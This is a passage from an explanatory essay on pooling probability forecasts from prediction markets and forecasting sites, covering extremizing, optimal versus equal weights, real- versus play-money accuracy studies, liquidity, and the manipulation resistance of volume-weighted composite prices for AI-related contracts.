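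so m² is smaller on average unless the two forecasts are always identical. The shortfall is a quarter of the average squared gap between them.

That last fact shows how large the flaw is for prediction venues. In the example, the forecasters are 60 points apart on a third of the events, and the best straight-line correction would move the average 47 percent farther from the overall frequency. If two calibrated venues typically differ by 3 points, and their averages vary as much across questions as in the example, the correction is less than half of one percent. Gebele and Matthes measured gaps of about this size between equivalent contracts, so averaging such a pair causes very little underconfidence.

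Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool by passing it through a two-parameter curve taken from the beta distribution. Setting both parameters to 2 turns a pooled probability P into 3P² − 2P³, so 80 percent becomes 89.6 percent and 25 percent becomes 15.6 percent. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that setting the parameters equal and above 1 raises pooled probabilities that are over 50 percent and lowers those under it, while setting both to 1 returns the ordinary linear pool. Analysts estimate the parameters and the weights from resolved questions.

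### Extremizing averages of individual forecasts

The strongest evidence for extremizing comes from large groups of people forecasting world events. Baron, Mellers and colleagues noticed that exponents above 1 improved the average forecast in such a group. Extremizing also improved the median, which puzzled them. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), they proposed one explanation that applies only to averages and another that applies to both.

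Averaging probabilities tends to pull the result toward 50 percent because the probability scale ends at 0 and 100. Suppose the best possible estimate is 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. Two forecasters misjudge those odds by a factor of five in opposite directions, so one says 99 percent and the other says 79. Their average is 89 percent, because there is far more room for error below 95 than above it. Averaging their log-odds gives 95 percent, and the median of a large group would also be close to that. An analyst who averages log-odds has therefore already corrected most of this problem.

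Missing information affects every kind of average. A forecaster who knows two facts that both point to YES may still say only 70 percent, because facts known to other people might point the other way. This caution is sensible and can make the individual's forecasts better calibrated. But when many people are cautious in this way and each knows different facts, the group knows more than any member's confidence reflects. If every forecaster's caution multiplies the log-odds by 0.5, raising the odds to an exponent of 2 undoes it, and in general the right exponent is 1 divided by the factor. Baron and colleagues point out that forecasters who already have all the available information shouldn't hold back, so the right exponent is then 1.

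Their data came from the first year of a forecasting study with 1,973 participants, who answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers used 80 questions with two possible answers. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise, then looked for the exponent that gave the lowest Brier score across all 80.

| Group and method | Best exponent | Brier score without extremizing | Brier score with it |
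|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. Means needed more extremizing than medians, and non-experts, who presumably felt they were missing more information, needed more than experts. Leaving out one question at a time barely changed the exponents. But the researchers chose the exponents using the same questions that produced the scores in the last column, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. They also report that in later work the best exponent was sometimes below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme.

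*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) builds extremizing into a one-parameter formula that works on log-odds. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the formula beat several widely used methods. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* accepts that extremizing has performed well but objects that the exponent gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom. Some exponent will nearly always improve the score on past questions, even if the forecasts were never systematically underconfident.

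### Should an analyst extremize venues that share their news?

The correct combined probability depends on how much evidence the two venues' prices share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with two experts forecasting the flip of a coin that may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. Each expert has seen one earlier flip land heads, so each gives a probability of two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the correct pooled probability is two thirds, but if they saw different flips, it is three quarters, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.6. The experts' forecasts are the same in both cases, so the forecasts alone can't show which pooled probability is correct.

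Most real cases fall in between. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes forecasters who study articles about an election, sometimes the same ones, and use different parts of what they read. Suppose two venues both say 80 percent, and public news alone would have moved either of them from 50 to 75 percent. The odds from public news are 3, and private information at each venue has multiplied them by 4/3. Someone with all this information would multiply 3 by 4/3 twice and get odds of 5.3, or 84 percent, so the right exponent is 1.2. An exponent of 1.5 would give 89 percent. Treating the venues as fully independent would give 94 percent, because it would count the public news twice.

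Traders on AI questions probably share even more information than this. Model releases, leaderboard scores and company filings are public, and traders on one exchange can look up the price on another. Arbitrage (trading on price gaps between exchanges) also spreads information between them. When two prices agree for these reasons, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. If traders on both exchanges overreacted to the same headline, the best exponent would be below 1.

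Exponents fitted to individuals' forecasts are also poorly suited to market prices because a price already combines many people's information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, studied forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and separated gains in accuracy into lower bias, less noise and better use of information. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets improved all three. A market price therefore probably already includes some of the improvement that extremizing is meant to add to an average of individual forecasts.

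The extremizing formula also pushes probabilities away from 50 percent, which is the right starting point only for events that happen about half the time. Suppose 10 percent of comparable events happen, and two venues with separate evidence have each moved from 10 to 30 percent. Combining their evidence correctly gives 62 percent, but extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 moves the estimate the wrong way, to 22 percent. Many AI contracts ask whether something unusual will happen by a near deadline, and for those a price of 30 cents may already reflect strong evidence in favour.

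It can still be reasonable to extremize some sources. A forecasting site that averages the forecasts of people who work separately and can't see the current average resembles Baron and colleagues' study much more than it resembles an exchange. If that site's resolved questions show underconfidence, an analyst can extremize its average before pooling it with other sources. For exchanges whose traders read the same news and watch each other's prices, an exponent of 1 is the better default, and anyone who uses a larger one should be able to name the information that one venue has and the other lacks.

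### The weights that minimize error

The examples so far have used equal weights, but if one source is more accurate than the other, it should usually get more weight. A source's error is the difference between its number and the probability that a fully informed person would give. If neither source is too high or too low on average, the best weights depend on the typical sizes of the two errors, s1 and s2, and the correlation between the errors, c.

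In a linear pool with weight w on source 1 and 1 − w on source 2, the average squared error is

w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·c·s1·s2.

This is a U-shaped curve in w. Its slope is zero where

w·s1² − (1 − w)·s2² + (1 − 2w)·c·s1·s2 = 0,

and solving for w gives the best weight on source 1:

w1 = (s2² − c·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2c·s1·s2).

Suppose source 1 is typically off by 5 points and source 2 by 10, so s1 = 0.05 and s2 = 0.10. If their errors are uncorrelated, source 1 gets a weight of 0.8. If the correlation between their errors is c = 0.5, source 1's weight is 0.0075/0.0075 = 1, and source 2 gets no weight. If c = 0.8, source 1's weight is 0.0060/0.0045 ≈ 1.33, and source 2's is −0.33.

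| Correlation of errors | Best weight on better source | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, 80/20 | Typical error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 4.9 points | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 points | 5.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 4.5 points | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |

Source 2 can get a negative weight when the two sources' errors are highly correlated and source 2's are twice as large, because source 2 then mostly exaggerates source 1's mistakes. If source 1 is at 40 percent and source 2 is at 50, both are probably too high, and the formula returns 36.7 percent. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is lower than the ratio of the smaller error to the larger one, a ratio of 0.5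 in this example.

An analyst shouldn't use a negative weight in practice, because it depends on knowing the correlation accurately. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the analyst used the weights for 0.8, the typical error would be 5.8 points, which is worse than ignoring source 2. It is safer to conclude that a poor source that mostly copies a better one can be left out.

The formula looks unusable because nobody observes the fully informed probability. But luck in how events turn out adds the same amount to both sources' Brier scores, so it cancels in the difference between them. Let B1 and B2 be the two sources' Brier scores on the same questions, and D the average squared gap between their numbers. The weight becomes

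w1 = 1/2 + (B2 − B1) / (2D).

The best weight is therefore a half, plus an adjustment for the difference in scores. In the example with c = 0.5, the scores differ by 0.0075 and D is also 0.0075, which again gives a weight of 1. The same algebra shows that the Brier score of a plain average is the average of the two Brier scores minus D/4, so averaging two venues always scores better than picking one at random, and the gain grows as they disagree more.

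### Why equal weights often beat estimated ones

For more than fifty years, forecasters have found that simple averages often beat averages with weights calculated from past performance. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the calculated weights are supposed to be the best ones. Claeskens and colleagues explain that the proof that these weights are optimal assumes they are known, but in practice analysts estimate them from limited data, and errors in the weights add to the error of the combined forecast.

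In the simplest case, the estimated weight is unrelated to the current forecasts and correct on average. Its estimation error then raises the squared error of the combined forecast by the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by D, the average squared gap between the sources. Using a weight of one half instead raises it by D multiplied by the squared distance between the best weight and one half. Equal weights are therefore more accurate whenever the typical error in the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half. For example, if the best weight is 0.65, an estimate that is typically off by 0.2 does worse than equal weights. When the same data produce both the weights and the forecasts, the combined forecast can also be biased even if every source is unbiased.

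Claeskens and colleagues tested this by simulating two forecasts of an artificial time series a million times, each time using 30 past observations to estimate the optimal weights. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated weights typically raised the combined forecast's error variance by 3 to 4 percent compared with equal weights. When one forecast's error variance was more than twice the other's, the estimated weights reduced the combined forecast's error variance by about 15 percent.

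The simulation also tested a simpler estimate that ignores the correlation and weights each source by the inverse of its average squared error. It did almost as well as equal weights when the forecasts were similar and nearly as well as the full formula when they weren't. Smith and Wallis recommended this simplification in 2009 because estimating the correlation adds another possible source of error. But ignoring the correlation reduces accuracy when it is high. At a correlation of 0.8, as the 80/20 column in the table above shows, the simplified weights have a typical error of 5.7 points, compared with 5 for source 1 alone.

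Weights for prediction venues are unusually hard to estimate because the venues' prices are so close together. Suppose an analyst has 50 resolved questions on which two venues always differed by 3 points, so D is 0.0009. On one of those questions, venue 1's price was 72 percent and venue 2's was 75, so venue 2 scored slightly better if the event happened and venue 1 did if it didn't. Changing the outcome of that one question changes the estimated weight by 0.67, enough to turn a small preference for one venue into a large preference for the other. The small gaps also make the weights less important, though. With prices of 72 and 75, every weight between 0 and 1 gives a combined probability within that 3-point range.

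*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that simple averages usually outperform complex models, which need large training sets that are not typically available for human experts. There is even less data on resolved AI questions that several venues asked in the same words.

Equal weighting, however, assumes that the sources are about equally good. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) makes this point about combining language models, where equal weights may fail on tasks that need specialized knowledge. An analyst can know that a source is bad without estimating anything. A market with two traders whose last trade was a month ago, for example, should get less weight than an active exchange, or none.

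Equal weights can also be a poor choice when some sources copy each other. The formula gives two equally accurate sources half the weight each, however correlated they are, but with three sources the correlation matters. Suppose venues A, B and C have errors of the same size, A and B have a correlation of 0.8 because traders arbitrage between them, and C's errors are independent. The weights that minimize the error are about 26 percent each for A and B and 47 percent for C. Weighting each venue by a third would give two thirds of the total to A and B, which together are close to one opinion. If an analyst doesn't know the correlation but has good reason to think that A and B move together, averaging A and B first and then averaging the result with C gives weights of 25, 25 and 50 percent, very close to the best ones.

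## Experiments and matched comparisons: real money, play money and reputation

Equal weights make sense for two venues only if neither is clearly worse. Play-money markets and forecasting sites are the obvious candidates for a lower weight, because users there risk only their reputation. To test whether these venues are less accurate, researchers have used matched comparisons, which score several venues on the same questions, and experiments, which randomly assign people to a market or a poll.

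### The same football games for dollars and for play money

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices on two sites for 208 American football games in late 2003. Traders on TradeSports bet dollars. Traders on NewsFutures bet play money, and the richest could spend it on a few prizes at monthly auctions. Both sites offered equivalent contracts on each game, priced from 0 to 100, and the researchers used the last price on each site before noon on game day.

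The sites predicted equally well. The favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9 percent of their games. On NewsFutures the figures were 65.6 and 66.8. Both sites had a Brier score of 0.219, differing by less than 0.0001. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th. The average of all contestants' forecasts ranked 39th, with a Brier score of 0.227.

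Some evidence suggested that a mixture would beat either site. A trader who bought on TradeSports whenever NewsFutures had the higher price, and sold whenever NewsFutures had the lower one, would have earned 4.8 percent. Trading on NewsFutures by the same rule, using TradeSports prices, would have earned 8.0 percent. Both figures assume that the trader could still trade at the last price. If each site's prices could correct the other's, the best estimate was probably somewhere between them. A regression of the results on the two prices gave them weights of 0.50 and 0.51.

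Those weights are only weak evidence for a plain average. Their standard errors were 0.75 and 0.72, so the data also fit a weight of 1 on either site. The prices differed by only 3.4 points on average, which is too little to show over 208 games which site should get more weight. Gaps of that size imply that a plain average would have improved the Brier score by about 0.0005, or a fifth of 1 percent. Going from equal weights to 70/30 would have moved the typical forecast by 0.7 points.

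Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives influence to people who got rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On NewsFutures the only way to get rich was to predict well, and some traders had built up 20,000 times the starting allowance. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't separate the two effects. Football is also an easy case for play money, because the press covers every team in detail and leaves little for traders motivated by real money to find.

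In 2006, other researchers extended the comparison to non-sports events and found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money ones. They used a variant of a sequential test, which adds questions one at a time until the evidence clearly favours one side. AI questions probably resemble those events more than they resemble football, because someone who follows company filings and benchmark results closely can know things that most traders don't.

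A statistically significant difference can still be small, and the best weight depends on its size relative to the gap between the prices. Suppose the real-money venue's Brier score is better by 0.005. If the two venues typically differ by 10 points, the formula in the previous section gives the real-money venue a weight of 75 percent. If they typically differ by 15 points, the weight is 61 percent. For prices of 30 and 40 cents, going from equal weights to 75/25 moves the estimate by 2.5 points.

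Today's venues are harder to match. An essay in Asterisk (2026) examined about 13,500 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, but they overlapped too little with the questions on Manifold and Metaculus to compare accuracy. Comparing each venue's average score would be misleading, because some questions are harder than others. A perfectly calibrated venue scores about 0.05 on events that are 95 percent likely and 0.25 on coin flips. The essay, by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, argues that the big exchanges may be more accurate than older methods but haven't demonstrated it.

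### Random assignment to markets or polls

In matched comparisons, a difference in accuracy could also come from the people instead of the incentive, because each venue attracts its own users. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, avoided this problem by assigning volunteers at random.

Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, report on two seasons in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. Some traded play money on an order-book exchange, where the researchers ranked them by earnings. The others entered probabilities, alone or in teams, and the researchers ranked them by Brier score. Participants received gift cards for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. The experiment therefore compares two ways of collecting forecasts from people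 competing for standing, and it can't show what real money would have added.

In both seasons, the exchange's prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls were more accurate than the exchange only when the researchers combined the forecasts with a statistical method that favours recent forecasts, gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes the result. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

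In a later season, the method used only the most recent 20 percent of forecasts on each question in the ordinary team polls, and it gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times as much weight as the median one. The researchers chose these settings using data from earlier seasons, so the settings were not fitted to the questions used to score the method.

A poll can therefore be more or less accurate than a market, depending on how its organizers combine the answers. Metaculus's recency-weighted median uses one step of the full method, but it doesn't single out forecasters with good records. It is probably more accurate than the simple average, which lost to the market, and less accurate than the full method, which beat it.

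### Who is forecasting

The project's fourth season also tested the effect of choosing the forecasters. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared four groups on the same 136 questions. Two were groups of elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2 percent of their group in an earlier season. The other two were much larger and included everyone else. The market again used play money, but with an automated market maker instead of an order book.

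The scores below add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2. A forecast on a yes/no question gets twice the score it would get on the scale used so far.

| | Large, unselected crowd | Small, elite crowd | Improvement from elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Team polls, statistically combined | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

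The choice of people mattered about three times as much as the choice between polls and markets. On average, elite crowds scored 0.045 better than large ones. Polls scored 0.015 better than markets, but that difference could be due to chance. Even a plain average of two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, scored 0.176, better than the 0.228 for a plain average of the large poll's members.

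The elite forecasters' advantage may not come entirely from skill. The project invited them to workshops and grouped those in polls into teams, which probably made them try harder. Assignment to markets or polls also wasn't random, since 107 of the 261 chose for themselves and most of those preferred polls. The comparison between elite markets and elite polls is therefore weaker than the one between the large crowds.

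An experiment in the third season explains why polls beat markets in the 2017 results but only tied with them here. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of two play-money markets that differed only in whether they used an order book or an automated market maker. Over 147 questions, the market maker's prices were more accurate, scoring 0.211 against the order book's 0.245. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. By the time questions resolved, the two were almost equally accurate.

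Thin order books are common on AI questions, so a rarely traded contract on a real-money exchange may not deserve more weight than a play-money market with a market maker. The experiment doesn't show how much money an order book needs to avoid this problem.

Among the project's ordinary forecasters, rankings in one season correlated with rankings in the next at 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's year. A correlation of 0.20 suggests that a year of trading on about a hundred questions moves wealth to the better forecasters quite slowly. The difference disappeared at the very top, where the best traders, once moved into elite polls, did as well as people who had qualified through polls.

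### Does a mixture beat the best single source?

The useful comparison for a mixture is with the best source. Scoring better than the weaker source proves little, because an analyst who knew which source was better could have used that one alone.

*Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) combined the forecasts of 1,966 people from the same contest in several ways and compared the results with TradeSports and NewsFutures prices for 210 games of the 2003 football season. The best pools and the markets were equally accurate. The logarithmic pool gave bolder forecasts than the linear one. A plain average did well, and weighting people by their past performance didn't improve it.

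That last result seems to contradict the Good Judgment Project, but the two teams used very different weights. Chen and colleagues weighted people by their accumulated contest points and, when some totals were negative, added a constant to everyone's so that the lowest became zero. If the worst contestant has −1,500 points, a typical one has 0 and the best has 500, their weights are proportional to 0, 1,500 and 2,000, so the best forecaster counts only a third more than a typical one. A weighting this mild hardly changes an average of almost 2,000 people. The football result is therefore weak evidence against using track records, although it shows how little an analyst loses by ignoring them when everyone has the same public information.

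Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, directly tested a mixture of market prices and stated beliefs. The Good Judgment Project had assigned 535 people to a play-money exchange, where each time they placed an order they had to state their own probability for the event. This produced a price and a poll from the same people at the same moment, on 113 yes/no questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers combined the stated beliefs with the project's statistical method and averaged the result with the price. The scores are again on the scale from 0 to 2.

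| | Whole question | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Combined beliefs | 0.210 | 0.232 | 0.191 |
| Average of the two | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.181 |

Over the whole life of the questions, the average was no better than the beliefs alone. It was 3 percent worse than the beliefs in the first half. In the second half, when the price had become the better of the two sources, the average beat the price by 2 percent.

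The average beat the price on 85 percent of the questions, and the improvement was statistically significant. The beliefs alone also beat the price, by about 7 percent according to these scores (the article's text gives 12), but that difference could have been chance. An analyst who didn't know in advance which source would do better would have been safer using the average.

The scores also imply that the price and the combined beliefs typically differed by about 13 points, and that the best mixture would have put about 75 percent of the weight on the beliefs. That mixture would have scored 0.208, only 1 percent better than the beliefs alone, and nobody could have known the best weight beforehand.

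Careful aggregation was essential here too. A plain average of the stated beliefs scored 0.283, far worse than the price. Using only the most recent fifth of the beliefs lowered the score to 0.249, also weighting people by their records lowered it to 0.217, and then extremizing lowered it to 0.210. Extremizing didn't help the price, but it did help the elite market in the fourth season, where an exponent of 1.32 improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161. Experiments on play-money markets therefore don't settle whether prices need extremizing.

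Dana and colleagues also estimated when the price becomes less accurate than the beliefs. With no spread and the outcome imminent, the price scored 0.042 better. Each additional month before resolution reduced that advantage by 0.014, and each additional 10 points of spread reduced it by about 0.020. On these estimates, the price and the beliefs are equally accurate three months before resolution if there is no spread, and about seven weeks before if the spread is 10 points. The researchers also tested whether the market was missing opinions from offers that nobody had accepted, but adding the beliefs behind those offers didn't improve the forecast. Early on, the beliefs were mainly better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, which suggests that they contained information the price didn't.

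**Prices and AI forecasts.** An AI system can forecast any question within minutes, but most AI forecasts are currently worse than the market price. *The copier line*, a forum post about the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. Of the benchmark's 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the market price. Two did significantly better, but only without a correction for the number of tests. Cassi beat the price by 0.022 on the Brier score, and the median of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) beat it by 0.017. The post argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out in advance.

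A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still improve it when the two are combined. If the AI forecast gets the weight w from the previous section's formula, the mixture's Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 1) is lower than the market's by w² × D, where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The AI forecast helps as long as its score is worse than the market's by less than D.

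Suppose the market scores 0.110 and the AI system 0.120. If they typically differ by 15 points, the mean squared difference D is 0.0225, the AI system's best weight is 28 percent, and the mixture scores about 0.108, which is 1.6 percent better than the market alone. If they typically differ by 10 points, D is 0.01 and the best weight is zero. The AI system's best weight therefore depends on how much it disagrees with the market as well as on how much less accurate it is.

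If an AI system sees the market price before it makes a forecast, its answer will probably stay close to that price. D will then be small, and the system can be almost as accurate as the market without adding anything. A forecast made without the price will usually have a worse score but a larger D, which makes it easier to see whether the forecast adds anything. The weight should come from earlier questions on which the analyst recorded both the forecast and the market price.

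### What carries over to AI questions

In the football studies and the Good Judgment Project, everyone forecast the same event under nearly the same rules. Prediction venues seldom list AI contracts that match this closely. The football prices differed by 3.4 points on average, while the Anthropic IPO contracts described earlier differed by 39. Experiments on incentives can't explain a gap that large, so the analyst has to compare the resolution rules before choosing weights.

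A clear settlement rule can still measure the wrong thing. According to an Asterisk article, the few dozen markets on which laboratories will have the top models, with about $25 million in volume, are too poor to inform anyone's decisions. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, for example, settle by the rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. If a forecasting site asks which model will do best on an objective test, averaging its forecast with Kalshi's price combines answers to two different questions, however accurate both venues are.

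AI questions also tend to stay open longer than those in the experiments. The Good Judgment Project's median question lasted 82 days, and only a quarter lasted more than 153. Polls had the largest advantage over play-money markets when resolution was far away, which is a reason to give a forecasting site at least as much weight as an exchange on a question about 2028. But that extends the trend well beyond the data, and outdated forecasts are a bigger problem on slow questions. The polls that beat the markets had discarded most of their forecasts as out of date, so their record isn't a reason to trust a forecasting site where only a few people have updated since the last major model release.

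There are also too few resolved AI questions to repeat these experiments. With 136 questions, the estimated difference between markets and polls had a standard error of 0.010. With 20 questions it would be about 0.026, which is larger than the measured difference between the two systems and more than half the advantage of elite forecasters. An analyst therefore has to use weights estimated on other subjects. This is riskiest for the largest effect, the elite forecasters' advantage, because they earned their status on questions about elections, treaties and wars and might not be as far ahead on benchmark scores or chip exports.

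On this evidence, the type of incentive justifies only a small difference in weight. If a real-money exchange and a forecasting site are both active and ask the same question, an analyst could start with equal weights and move to perhaps 60/40 in favour of the exchange when the answer depends on information that takes effort to find. With the exchange at 30 percent and the site at 40, this changes the combined estimate from 35 percent to 34. A group's proven forecasting record justifies a larger shift in weight, whether its members bet dollars, play money or only their reputations.

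## Trading data: liquidity and volume as weights

The amount of trading behind a price might justify a larger difference in weight than the type of incentive does. The same AI question may have a one-cent spread and $50,000 of offers on one venue and a ten-cent spread and $500 of offers on another. People trust the more liquid price because they think it is more accurate and harder to manipulate. The evidence that it is harder to manipulate is much better than the evidence that it is more accurate.

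### Are liquid prices more accurate?

Bellwether, a project that publishes combined prices for event contracts, originally planned to weight venues by liquidity. Its *How We Built a Trustworthy Price* describes a test of that plan on about 3,000 resolved Polymarket and Kalshi markets. Markets with narrow spreads weren't systematically more accurate than markets with wide ones, and depth predicted accuracy even less well. The result held across markets, over time, and among markets at similar prices. Bellwether gives no coefficients or margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the data rule out a modest advantage for liquid markets or are too noisy to show one.

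*Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) reached a similar result with better documentation. Tetlock recorded the order books of the betting exchange TradeSports about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. The study compares prices with outcomes for one-day contracts, mostly on sports games and stock indexes, and measures liquidity by spread, depth and volume.

Liquid contracts were no better calibrated than illiquid ones. Traders overpriced unlikely outcomes relative to likely ones by a similar amount in both, though the details depended on the measure of liquidity. Among the financial contracts, those with the deepest order books had almost no such bias, but those with the narrowest spreads had a bias of 5 or 6 points.

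Liquid prices also stayed closer to 50 percent. Traders often withdraw offers when they expect news, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of liquidity with the effect of news. Tetlock therefore used changes in liquidity that came from trading in unrelated markets, such as busy sports markets, which seemed to distract financial traders. For a typical financial contract priced at 75, a widening of the spread from 2 to 4 points was associated with a price of about 83. This part of the study measures how far prices were from 50, not whether they were right, so it relies on the finding that calibration was similar.

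Tetlock's explanation is that some people leave their offers up when news arrives, so informed traders must buy up all the old offers before the price can move. During games and trading sessions, people who accepted offers just after a burst of trades earned more than 1 percent, and those who had posted the offers lost the same amount. Before the events began, the posters earned about 1 percent because their offers kept the price from overreacting to uninformed orders.

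This evidence applies only partly to AI contracts. An AI contract that runs for a year probably spends most of that time in quiet periods, when standing offers helped. Tetlock also excluded markets with spreads above 10 points or fewer than ten contracts of volume or depth, so the results don't show that a nearly empty order book is as good as an active one. People who post offers may also no longer lose money, since Zang and colleagues found that they now tend to profit on Polymarket.

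Newer Polymarket data are mixed. *OpenMarket* (2026) reports a Brier score of about 0.162 when contracts on short-term price movements had a spread of one cent, and 0.185 when the spread was wider. However, the outcome may have been less certain when spreads were wide. Perfectly calibrated prices of 80 and 75.5 percent would produce almost the same two scores.

By contrast, Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that among 1,019 resolved markets, those with wider spreads had lower (better) Brier scores. They suggest that obscure markets attract specialists while popular ones attract casual bettors. The obscure markets may also have been on easier questions. Bellwether reports that Clinton and Huang found PredictIt, which capped positions at $850, more accurate than the far more liquid Polymarket on the 2024 US election.

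High volume may still be a sign of broad participation. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much of the volume in each of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets came from a few accounts. In the busiest groups of markets, trading was as spread out as if 71 to 77 accounts had traded equal amounts, compared with 10 to 23 in the less busy groups. A price that depends on ten accounts is more exposed to one person's mistake, but this alone doesn't show that it is less accurate.

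Together, these results support ignoring markets with almost no trading, but not giving one active market several times the weight of another because it is more liquid.

### The cost of pushing a price

A thin market can be right, but a few thousand dollars may be enough to move it. Bellwether measures this risk with a robustness score. For each venue that lists a contract, it simulates larger and larger orders against the live order book until the price moves by 5 cents, and records the cost in dollars. The contract's score is the lowest of these costs, because someone who wants a misleading headline needs to move the price on only one venue.

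Suppose YES trades at 30 cents, and the order book offers 1,000 contracts at 31 cents, 1,500 at 32, 2,000 at 33 and 1,500 at 34. Buying all of them costs $1,960 and leaves the lowest offer at 35 cents. If the true probability is 30 percent, the 6,000 contracts are worth $1,800 on average, so the buyer's expected loss is $160 plus fees. The $1,960 is therefore the capital needed to move the price, and a trader who has that much may expect to lose far less.

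The score also doesn't account for how old a price is. Bellwether gives the example of a market with $500,000 of offers and no trade for eight hours, whose price is hard to move but may be out of date. Bellwether therefore shows the age of the price separately.

*Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) derives how to combine prices so that the combined figure is as expensive as possible to move. If each extra cent of distortion costs more than the last, the best rule is a weighted average, with each price weighted in proportion to how expensive it is to move.

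For example, suppose moving a price by x cents costs $90 × x² on venue A and $10 × x² on venue B. With equal weights, the cheapest way for a manipulator to raise the average by 1 cent is to move A by 0.2 cents and B by 1.8 cents, which costs $36. With weights of 90 percent on A and 10 percent on B, the cheapest way is to move both prices by 1 cent, which costs $100. In the log-utility model described earlier, depth is proportional to traders' wealth, so weighting by depth would also approximate the price in a single merged market.

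If moving a price costs the same however far it moves, the best rule is instead the unweighted median. Suppose three venues are at 30, 32 and 34 cents, and someone pushes the last one to 60. The mean jumps from 32 to 40.7 cents, but the median stays at 32. When there is both a fixed cost and one that depends on how far the price moves, the best rule in Hernando-Veciana's model is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest prices. With only two venues, the median is the same as the plain average and gives no protection.

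These rules make manipulation as expensive as possible but don't account for which venue is better informed. They are useful when someone might try to distort a price, such as a company that wants the public to think its model is winning.

### Bellwether's composite price

Bellwether combines venues by treating all their trades as one stream and computing a volume-weighted average price:

composite = sum of (price × contracts) / total contracts.

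In its example, 40,000 contracts trade on Polymarket at around 58 cents and 5,000 trade on Kalshi at around 35 cents. The volume-weighted composite is (40,000 × 58 + 5,000 × 35) / 45,000, or 55.4 cents, compared with a plain average of 46.5 cents.

The calculation normally covers the last six hours. If fewer than ten trades took place in that time, Bellwether extends the window to 12 hours and then to 24. If nobody has traded for 24 hours, it shows the last composite and labels it stale.

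Bellwether describes the weights as dollar sizes, but its formula uses contract counts. Contract counts are the better choice because they always give YES and NO composites that add up to a dollar. Weighting the example by dollars gives 56.4 cents for YES and 45.7 cents for NO, a total of 102.1 cents. The total is too high because a contract at 58 cents costs more than one at 35, so dollar weights favour the higher price for both YES and NO.

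An average over time also reacts slowly to news. Suppose a contract trades steadily at 30 cents for five hours, a lab announces a release date, and the contract trades at 60 cents for the sixth hour. The six-hour composite is 35 cents if trading volume is even, and about 41 cents if volume triples after the announcement. The averaging that causes this delay also protects against short bursts of manipulation. An analyst who knows about the announcement should start the window after it.

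Volume weighting gives no weight to a venue with no trades in the window, even if dozens of people have posted up-to-date offers there. For an AI contract that trades a few times a day, the midpoint of a narrow bid-ask spread is usually a better measure of current opinion than an average of old trades.

The better defence of volume weighting is that it resists manipulation. Bellwether argues that the market with more informed trading naturally gets more weight, but liquidity didn't predict accuracy in its own test, which undermines that argument.

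### Why volume weighting resists manipulation

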